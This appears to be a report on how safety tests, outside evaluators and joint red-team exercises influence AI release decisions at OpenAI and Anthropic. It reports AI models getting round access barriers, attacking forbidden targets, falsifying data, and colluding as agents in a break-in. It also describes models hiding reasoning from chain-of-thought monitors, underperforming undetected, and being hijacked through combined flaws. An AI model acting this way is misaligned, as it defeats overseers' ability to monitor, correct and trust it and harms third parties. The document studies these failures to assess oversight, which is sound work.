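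3. Have the new model write an answer in its place.
4. Use software to look for bad behaviour in the new answers and count how often it occurs.

Ordinary safety tests use difficult or suspicious prompts, so they reveal little about how common a problem will be, and models can often recognize them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified almost all examples from some traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

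OpenAI checked the method on about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, it recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before the release. Across several models, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, such a forecast would have been about 15 or 7. The worst forecasts were off by a factor of about ten. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A sample of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million.

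Programming agents are harder to simulate because they run commands, open files and wait for replies. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the computer and return believable results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past tasks from the company's own staff. A monitor rated each run from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

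| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks with a flag at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning that showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra got 53% fewer serious flags, a gap that chance alone is unlikely to explain. A rough calculation that treats the flags as independent puts the reduction between 30% and 69%. Neither model got a level 4 flag, which would mean that a bad act was part of a wider plan. With none in 54,218 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000.

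Astra suspected more often than Sol that it was being tested, which might explain why it behaved better. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is some evidence against this explanation, though the check can't catch suspicions that a model didn't write down.

OpenAI used these figures to support a release. It says that earlier simulations informed its safeguards and release decisions, but it doesn't name a release that any of them stopped. In a simulation of GPT-5.5 as a programming agent for OpenAI's staff, the model misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, and OpenAI still released it in April 2026. The extra misbehaviour may have been mostly minor, as it usually is in these simulations, but a forecast has little influence if the company would release the model whatever the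 result.

### Did OpenAI fix the causes or the symptoms?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that better scores may mean only that a developer has patched specific faults without fixing their cause. For example, a model that cares too much about finishing its task may ignore a block on a command, take a password it wasn't given and claim to have run a test it skipped. A developer that notices these habits can train each one away, which improves the scores, but the model may still do something equally bad in a situation nobody has thought to test.

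A fair test of this objection needs situations that the developer hasn't trained the model for, and OpenAI has run some tests like this. It built one after it had finished training Astra, in which the model meets a barrier during a task, such as being denied access. Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that they weren't supposed to attack. Sol attacked it 55% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI says it hadn't trained Astra on planted targets, although it had penalised cheating in other tasks. Astra must therefore have learned something more general than a list of forbidden acts.

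UK AISI's tests were less reassuring. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 attempts, Astra attacked outside software projects, for example by inventing fake identities to get malicious code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500. A model that had fully learned the principle shouldn't need the explicit rule. However, Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and UK AISI couldn't tell how much this affected its behaviour.

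The case of GPT-6.1 Astra strengthens Greenblatt's objection. Within four weeks of calling Astra its best-aligned model, OpenAI cancelled the next version, partly because it was more deceptive. If OpenAI had removed the cause of such behaviour in Astra, one might have expected the improvement to survive a modest update. Further training could also have created the problem again, but that would mean the improvement was fragile, which matters almost as much to anyone deciding on the next release.

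### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra even though tests showed that its chain of thought revealed less than Sol's. The company relies heavily on reading its models' chain of thought to catch misbehaviour.

Astra often wrote shorter reasoning that left out the incriminating part. It could also control what it wrote, which OpenAI tested by asking models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters or thinking about something other than the question. In reasoning of similar length, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. UK AISI found a similar jump. It also estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve only those that take a person under 4 minutes.

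In a further test, OpenAI told the models to do badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly every case with Sol and fewer than 11% with Astra. Developers use tests to decide whether a model is dangerous, so a model that could deliberately fail them undetected could undermine that decision.

OpenAI gave three reasons for releasing Astra anyway. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. Astra broke fewer rules than Sol overall. It also seemed unable to hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it could probably conceal only misbehaviour that requires little reasoning.

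The second reason depends partly on the monitors that the bad result calls into question. In the simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought. If the monitor detected a smaller share of Astra's serious misbehaviour than of Sol's, the improvement would be smaller than it appeared. There would be no improvement if the detection rate for Astra was 34/73, or 47%, of the rate for Sol, for example if the monitor caught 37% of Astra's serious acts and 80% of Sol's.

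That is probably too pessimistic. Monitors that could also see the model's actions caught almost everything in several of the tests, and Astra's actions showed that it behaved well around the planted targets. But some of the 53% reduction could easily come from weaker monitoring, and OpenAI's figures don't show how much.

OpenAI got the hacking result and the monitoring result at about the same time, and only the hacking result is known to have delayed the release. OpenAI had defined a Critical level for hacking in advance and had safeguards it could add, but it had no published limit or quick fix for monitoring. It has since said it won't let monitoring get worse beyond some limit without new evidence that its models are aligned, though the system card gives no figure for that limit.

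### How long do outside testers get?

Outside testers must find a problem before it can delay a release, and they often have only a few days to look. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and testers disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen checked only part of it, so individual entries may be wrong. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI.

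| Model | Outside tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
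| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of serious risks. UK AISI had three business days to test Opus 4.6. The table can't establish a trend, because the testers did different jobs and many companies don't disclose how long testers had. But it shows no sign that testing periods are growing as the models become more capable.

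Computing power doesn't seem to be the main constraint. In its three days with Astra, Apollo ran one scenario 10,000 times to see whether the model would falsify research data, and a variation 20,000 times. Astra falsified data in 17 of the first 10,000 runs. But it often wrote that it was probably being tested, and did so in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence either way. To learn more, it would have needed to design scenarios that Astra was less likely to identify as tests, which takes people and time. Apollo had similarly declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because new experiments would have taken too long.

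A short test also leaves the developer little time to respond. METR first got access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the model went on sale. That was the longest schedule among the recent models. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch. In that time, a developer can adjust a filter or add a warning to the system card, but it can hardly retrain the model without delaying the release. Staff who test a model throughout its training can raise a problem months earlier. This may be one reason the findings behind the five restricted or cancelled releases seem to have come from inside the companies.

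### A delay without an incident

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. There was no finished model to test yet, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

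Anthropic hasn't attributed its training delay to a particular finding, so the only evidence that research caused it is the order of events. METR had recently criticised Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic had just said it had reached its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Either would be a sensible reason to wait. But Anthropic also had other reasons to look careful, because it was planning to sell shares and politicians and rivals were watching.

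The role of research here may be better described as conceptual use. Delaying training for six weeks to work on security makes sense only to people who already believe that a model can be dangerous before its release. Safety researchers have argued this for years, though the belief can't be credited to any single report or test. The delay may have little practical effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime.

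Test results are more likely to have caused the pause in releases. Anthropic must have judged that its filters weren't good enough, and it probably based that judgment on tests. Outsiders could check this if the company published how often the filters failed and how much they have to improve. If Anthropic then missed a planned launch because the filters still fell short, outsiders would have good evidence that a test had delayed a release.

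## Do researchers inside a company have more influence than those outside?

The findings behind the five restricted or cancelled releases seem to have come from the developers' own staff. This may not mean that companies listen more to insiders, because staff also run most of the tests and see each model first. Suppose a company's own researchers report 200 problems in a year and the company fixes 20, while outsiders report 10 and it fixes 3. Insiders then account for 20 of the 23 repairs, although the company acted on only 10% of their reports and 30% of the outsiders' reports. It is fairer to compare what people in each position can see and do, and health services have years of experience with researchers who are partly inside and partly outside.

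### Researchers in residence

A researcher in residence usually keeps a university post but works in a hospital or health authority as part of its team, often for a year or more. The knowledge broker in the Canadian trial had less than two weeks for each health department, and so could offer far less contact. Marshall and colleagues (2014), in *Moving improvement research closer to practice*, described someone who brings skills the team lacks, such as evaluating a new service, and works out with doctors and managers what the evidence means for them. If a hospital wants to send patients home sooner, for instance, the researcher might look up what other hospitals have tried, watch how a ward discharges people, and report early results while managers can still change the plan.

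*The role of embedded research in quality improvement* (Vindrola-Padros and colleagues, 2017) reviews accounts of researchers working inside healthcare organisations. Being inside helped them choose questions that staff cared about, get data and share findings early. It also divided their loyalties, because universities reward publications, which can take years, whereas a hospital may want an answer within a month and may not want embarrassing findings published. Researchers who make friends on a ward can also lose the distance needed to criticise it.

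There is little evidence that hospitals with a researcher in residence make better decisions. Most accounts come from the researchers or their hosts, and few studies compare a hospital with a similar one that had no researcher. *Addressing the challenges of knowledge co-production in quality improvement*, a 2019 follow-up by Vindrola-Padros and colleagues, is mainly about how to do the job, such as winning trust and agreeing on what the role covers. In *Embedding researchers into organisations*, Ward and colleagues (2021) found that British schemes varied widely in their aims and daily work, so the results of even a good trial of one scheme might not apply to the others.

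Hospitals also choose whether to host a researcher. Those that do are probably more interested in research than other hospitals, and might have used more of it even without one. The same problem affects AI developers, because the companies that let outside researchers in may be the ones most willing to listen to them.

### Three weeks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Researchers have visited AI developers for much shorter periods. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its internal monitoring. Anthropic had fixed some of the faults the testing revealed by the time METR (2026) described the exercise in March.

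That is a reported change to a safeguard, whereas METR's written review of the Opus 4.6 report, published the same month, is known to have changed only the report. But the two jobs were different, since a tester looks for specific faults, and engineers can usually fix those more easily than a company can supply missing evidence for an argument.

In October METR announced a similar exercise at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI models under control, spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring. In its summary, METR mentions a number of new vulnerabilities but no repairs. OpenAI may have fixed them without announcing it, so this case isn't yet evidence for or against the influence of visitors.

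### Six days at OpenAI

The visit with the most detailed public record came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents, and a day later it had an agreement with OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist and now listed as METR staff. They published their findings and the terms they worked under in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

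OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test's design had contributed. The first six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the last one.

Several of METR's other questions were out of scope, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident.

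OpenAI first planned a two-day visit at the end of July, then invited the investigators back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. Over the six days, the investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The return visits improved the evidence considerably. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts (records of what each agent did and wrote), which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That search may have missed agents that behaved differently. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main unauthorised message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with the unedited chain of thought.

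To check how complete their set of agents was, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. During the last visit, they also discovered that a word they had taken for a phase of a project was usually an agent's name.

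The three investigators couldn't read all the transcripts in six days, because each would have had to read about 70 a day, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. Sol made errors that they were slow to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on Sol. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed any.

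The investigators couldn't run the internal research model that accounted for the other 95%, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour, and could take weeks or months.

METR took no payment, which is its usual policy. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms of the visit. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

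The investigation's effect on OpenAI's safeguards is hard to establish. On the same day, OpenAI published its own report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The investigators hadn't seen it beforehand but say it drew partly on their work. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* mentions tighter isolation and more monitoring among OpenAI's new measures, but the agreement had put remedies of that kind out of scope.

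The investigators most clearly affected the evidence, since they pointed out what was missing and OpenAI supplied more. They may also have changed how OpenAI understood the incident, because the company was still investigating it while they were there. That would be conceptual use, which would be difficult to trace to a particular safeguard.

### Was it a good precedent?

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for investigating AI misbehavior. They thought it valuable that OpenAI brought in outsiders so early and answered their questions openly during a busy period.

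Critics thought the investigation's terms were far too narrow. The investigators had focused on one week, although the agents had misbehaved before it and continued afterwards. They couldn't ask whether the incident was part of a pattern, and they had relied on a model involved in the incident to help explain it. Some argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation can redact it. One thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly if OpenAI wouldn't let them examine how the agents' cooperation began. Another wanted something closer to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. It can demand evidence and decides for itself what to publish.

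The investigators concede that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. A researcher in residence at a hospital is in a similar position, because the people whose work they may need to criticise also decide whether they can stay.

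The investigation is fairly convincing on the questions it covers. It describes the gaps in its data in detail, and OpenAI had little to gain from the finding that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Refusing the terms would have left the public with only the company's account.

The agreement has a serious weakness as a model for future investigations, though, because a company that copied it could say that outsiders had investigated an incident without letting them ask whether its safeguards were adequate. Investigators who aren't allowed to assess the remedy also have little chance to improve it. The return visits, which weren't in the original plan, are probably the part most worth copying.

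### Evaluators who stay

Anthropic has since begun to host outsiders on a continuing basis. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October the company gave six METR employees equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

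Evaluators embedded in a company can follow a model through training, talk to employees directly, and see how the company decides what to build and release, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In principle, they could raise a problem months before a launch. But there are no standards yet for what they may see or how they should report it, so much depends on what each company agrees to.

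Payment is another difficulty. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither is available yet. METR relies on donations and turns down those from employees of leading AI companies.

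Social ties, as well as money, could bias outside researchers. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those people. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has.

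This last objection exposes a flaw in Amodei's comparison with banking. A bank supervisor works for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does, and the bank can't remove the supervisor. METR's team can only advise and publish. Still, Anthropic announced the team publicly and would have to explain why if the team suddenly left, which gives METR some protection that a confidential visitor lacks.

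Evaluators with access also achieve little if they lack the skill to use it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. An evaluator who relies on impressions from meetings may have influence inside the company but reach conclusions that are hard for anyone else to check.

### What permanent staff could change

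Permanent employees see more than visitors do, but interviews from the early 2020s suggest that this access often gave them little power. Rakova and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed people who worked on the ethics of AI at technology companies. Much of their work began in response to bad publicity. Some did it on top of their official jobs, and their employers judged them by measures of product success, so they got little credit for preventing harm.

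*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) describes three obstacles to ethics work inside companies. Companies organised their work around product launches, so a concern that might delay one was unwelcome. They rewarded measurable results, but ethical problems often couldn't be measured. And they reorganised their teams so often that ethics staff kept losing the colleagues they had won over. Without reliable support from above, employees who raised a problem took a personal risk, particularly those from marginalised groups.

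Companies can also limit what their employees publish. In December 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She left after the dispute. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

Meta's research on teenagers is a better-known example of insiders who found a problem but had limited power to act on it. In internal slides from 2019 and 2020, researchers at the company, then called Facebook, reported that Instagram made body-image problems worse for about one teenage girl in three. The public learned of this in September 2021, when *The Wall Street Journal* published documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied.

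Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on 11 of 12 issues, more of the affected girls said Instagram had helped than said it had harmed them. The researchers had also asked girls for their own impressions, which can't establish what Instagram caused. These are fair points about the size of the harm, but they don't explain how the company responded to a warning from its own staff.

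One of Facebook's responses, in 2021, was to let users hide the number of likes on posts. The *Journal* reported that the company had tested hiding likes and found no improvement in teenagers' well-being. Facebook offered the option anyway, partly because executives expected this to make the company look good. This is close to symbolic use, although the research didn't support the choice.

An employer can prevent a finding by stopping the study, which it can't do to a researcher who collects data independently. According to court filings unsealed in 2025, Facebook had stopped a study before the leak, after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta said the study's method was flawed. After the leak, the company closed some internal discussion groups about safety to most employees. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee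 that company lawyers had interfered with research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied this, pointing to nearly 180 studies of social issues that it had approved since 2022.

In 2023, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere in the company.

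Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, left that October, when the access was no longer worth the restrictions to him. He said he wanted to be more independent and that it had become hard to publish on everything he thought important.

The departures may have had some influence. OpenAI's board set up a safety committee less than two weeks after Leike resigned, and in September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release. OpenAI didn't present either step as a response to the resignations, so the only evidence of influence is the timing. A researcher who resigns to make a point can also do so only once, and gives up the access that made the warning credible.

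Safety staff at the largest AI developers are now in a stronger position than the people interviewed. Safety frameworks give them a formal role in release decisions, and tests of dangerous capabilities produce numbers that are harder to ignore than a general concern. When OpenAI's researchers objected to GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the company cancelled the launch.

Some of the old obstacles remain. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite testers' vague unease, and reorganisations continue, as the dispute over the company's preparedness team shows.

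### Access, speed, veto and freedom to publish

Researchers give up some freedoms when they gain access, and none of the positions comes with the power to stop a release.

| Position | Access | Speed | Power to stop a release | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewer | Documents and answers the company provides | Often after release | None | Varies, and Anthropic could veto METR's early reviews |
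| Visitor for days or weeks | Staff, data and sometimes systems, for an agreed purpose | Repairs possible soon after the visit | None | Own report, with redactions |
| Embedded evaluator | Similar to an employee's | Potentially during training | None | Own conclusions, with some redactions |
| Permanent staff | Usually the widest, if the company allows it | During training | Advice only, unless they are also executives | Employer's permission, apart from legally protected disclosures |

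Reviewers with more access tend to have more of their work redacted. Anthropic removed nothing from the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which relied on one internal report, but it heavily redacted the November assessment, for which METR saw far more internal data. METR had kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

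Redacting a finding reduces the pressure that customers, rivals and politicians can apply if executives ignore it, but doesn't make it less persuasive to the executives, who can read the full version. A researcher who has found a small, fixable problem therefore loses little by accepting redactions in return for access. The bargain is worse for a researcher whose finding would cost the company money, because the company may not act without public pressure.

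Researchers inside a company have a clear advantage in speed. An employee or embedded evaluator can mention a fault to the engineer responsible on the day they find it, while an outside reviewer may have to wait for documents, write a report and send it back for approval. But being early helps only if someone with authority is willing to act, and it was not enough for the researchers at Facebook.

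Employees and outsiders can make up for some of each other's limits. An employee who isn't allowed to publish a concern can tell an embedded evaluator where to look, and the evaluator can ask for the data and report on it. At OpenAI, conversations with staff helped Wijk and colleagues understand how the company had assembled its datasets. Evaluators don't always get such help. In 2025, METR got only one of the staff interviews it wanted for its first review of Anthropic.

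## Do joint exercises lead to changes?

Joint exercises in which government testers and a company attack one of the company's real systems have the best record of leading to repairs. Two developers can also test each other's models, or officials and executives can work through an imagined crisis in a tabletop exercise.

### Attacking a real system

In July 2025 US CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and runs programs for its users. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system worked before it attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two flaws but at first thought that other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone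 control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI's engineers first dismissed the flaws, but OpenAI says CAISI made that mistake. If OpenAI is right, a team with only a few days might have stopped before finding the attack.

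UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer. From May 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, looking for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work on almost any forbidden request. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some of their usual restrictions removed, internal rules on biological misuse, and the chain of thought of the models that monitored for such misuse. OpenAI also turned off some protections during testing so that UK AISI could examine the others separately.

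The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities. OpenAI dealt with some by changing the product, some by changing how it enforced its rules, and some by retraining its classifiers. UK AISI then attacked the updated version to test whether the repairs had worked.

OpenAI already had a reason to want these repairs. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company was treating the product as "High" for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. That decision required strong safeguards, so UK AISI was helping with work OpenAI had already decided to do.

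Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers, before and after it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the testers could also see the classifiers' scores and read about weaknesses the company already knew of. The teams were in touch every day during critical phases. The testers got past early versions with hidden instructions and disguised requests, and Anthropic patched or improved the classifiers in response. One universal jailbreak exposed a more general weakness, so Anthropic restructured the safeguard instead of blocking only that attack.

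UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaborations and says that they involved finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. UK AISI's part in the repairs is therefore a documented change. The one-day repair is at least a reported change, since the account of it comes from OpenAI. The account is believable because OpenAI admitted to a serious flaw in a product already in use and said how long the repair took.

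The amount of harm the repairs prevented is less certain. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the full set of safeguards much stronger by the end. By then, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they succeeded. But UK AISI had information and freedom that attackers lack, so it may have found some faults that nobody else would have. OpenAI also ran three other testing campaigns, totalling more than 5,000 hours, which might have found some of the same faults.

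### A filter for nuclear misuse

Anthropic also built a safeguard with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. They first assessed whether Claude could help spread nuclear weapons. Then, with the help of national laboratories, they developed a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, and Anthropic now uses it on conversations with Claude.

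Anthropic would have struggled to make this reported change alone, because much of the information about nuclear weapons is secret, so a private company can't easily tell which questions should worry it. NNSA contributed that missing knowledge, whereas the testers of the other safeguards mainly contributed attacks.

Even with an accuracy of 96%, most of the conversations the classifier flags could be harmless if worrying ones are rare. Suppose it checks 10,000 conversations about nuclear technology, of which 10 are worrying, and is right 96% of the time about both kinds. It would catch nine or ten of the worrying conversations but also flag about 400 harmless ones, so about one flag in 40 would be correct. Anthropic uses the classifier as part of a broader system for detecting misuse, and says early data suggest that it works well on real conversations.

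### Why the repairs came quickly

A working attack is hard to dispute. When METR questioned Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4.6, the company could answer some objections by rewording its report. Rewording wouldn't have answered a successful jailbreak, because the testers could have repeated it.

The testers also worked directly with the technical teams responsible for the safeguards. These teams could ask how an attack worked, try a fix and send back a new version without first having to persuade an advisory group that the problem deserved attention.

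Most of the repairs were also small. Retraining a classifier or changing a setting takes staff time, but it doesn't normally require postponing a launch or giving up a product. Anthropic's restructuring was a larger job, but the company had already committed to having the safeguard.

None of these faults is known to have delayed a release. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August while UK AISI's work continued. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the reported vulnerabilities it left unfixed.

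### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that they wouldn't interfere with the tests, and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini, which reason before they answer.

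| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions when a user's conflict with them | Slightly better than o3, the best of OpenAI's models |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Generally worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements | Refused to answer as many as 70% of questions, but had low accuracy when they did answer |
| Avoiding scheming | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, while Opus 4 did worse with reasoning turned on |

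Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sabotage, self-preservation, flattery and help with misuse, and found no serious misalignment, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The o3 model behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped more readily with harmful requests.

A company's tests can be unfair to its own models. For one of its tests of how models handle conflicting instructions, OpenAI reused conversations in which people had tried to trick particular OpenAI models. Suppose two models each fall for 10% of all tricks, independently, and the testers keep only the tricks that worked on the first model. The first model will then fail every test and the second only 10%, although they are equally vulnerable. Partly for this reason, OpenAI warned against treating its results as exact comparisons.

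OpenAI didn't attribute any change in its models or safeguards to the exercise. It said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing research priorities, and that GPT-5, launched earlier in August, had already improved on flattery, false statements and misuse. Even if those improvements came after the exercise, that wouldn't show that the exercise caused them. No change at Anthropic is publicly known to have resulted from the exercise either.

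The exercise may have had more influence on how the companies test models. OpenAI valued Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, including some about whistleblowing, and wanted more standard tools for such tests. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic also aimed to improve evaluation methods. Neither company set out to find a particular fault and repair it together, which may be why the exercise produced nothing like OpenAI's one-day fix.

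### The war game that forecast failure in Vietnam

In September 1964, senior American officials played Sigma II, a war game about Vietnam, at the Pentagon. One team represented the United States, another represented its communist opponents, and a third group set the scenario and acted as umpire. The American team included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, who led the air force.

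In the game, the Americans bombed North Vietnam, mined its main harbour and sent more and more troops. Their opponents avoided a direct confrontation, moved soldiers into the South and shelled American airfields. The bombing destroyed every target on the original list, but North Vietnam kept fighting. The game suggested that bombing would strengthen North Vietnam's determination, and that the United States couldn't raise enough troops without declaring a national emergency.

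Less than six months later, the United States began a sustained bombing campaign. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) found little evidence that the Sigma games, played from 1962 to 1967, changed any important decision about the war. The organisers did much of what one would recommend. Each game took almost 1,000 hours of work, powerful people took part, and the results were consistent and reached cabinet officials.

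The games influenced some players. John McCone, the head of the CIA, and George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote that the games had made them less confident in bombing. Ball cited a recent game when he questioned plans for air attacks. But Bundy, LeMay and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, dismissed the games as biased or useless. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson.

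By April 1965, however, McCone was arguing for much heavier attacks on North Vietnam, according to a CIA history of the period, because he thought limited bombing would leave American troops stuck in a war they couldn't win. A player can evidently accept that a plan will fail and conclude that the country should try a more forceful version.

The finding about bombing might not have changed Johnson's mind even if he had seen it. In December 1964 he told his ambassador in Saigon that he had never believed air power would win the war, and that he was prepared to send more ground troops. The game's warning about how many troops this would take was more relevant to his decision.

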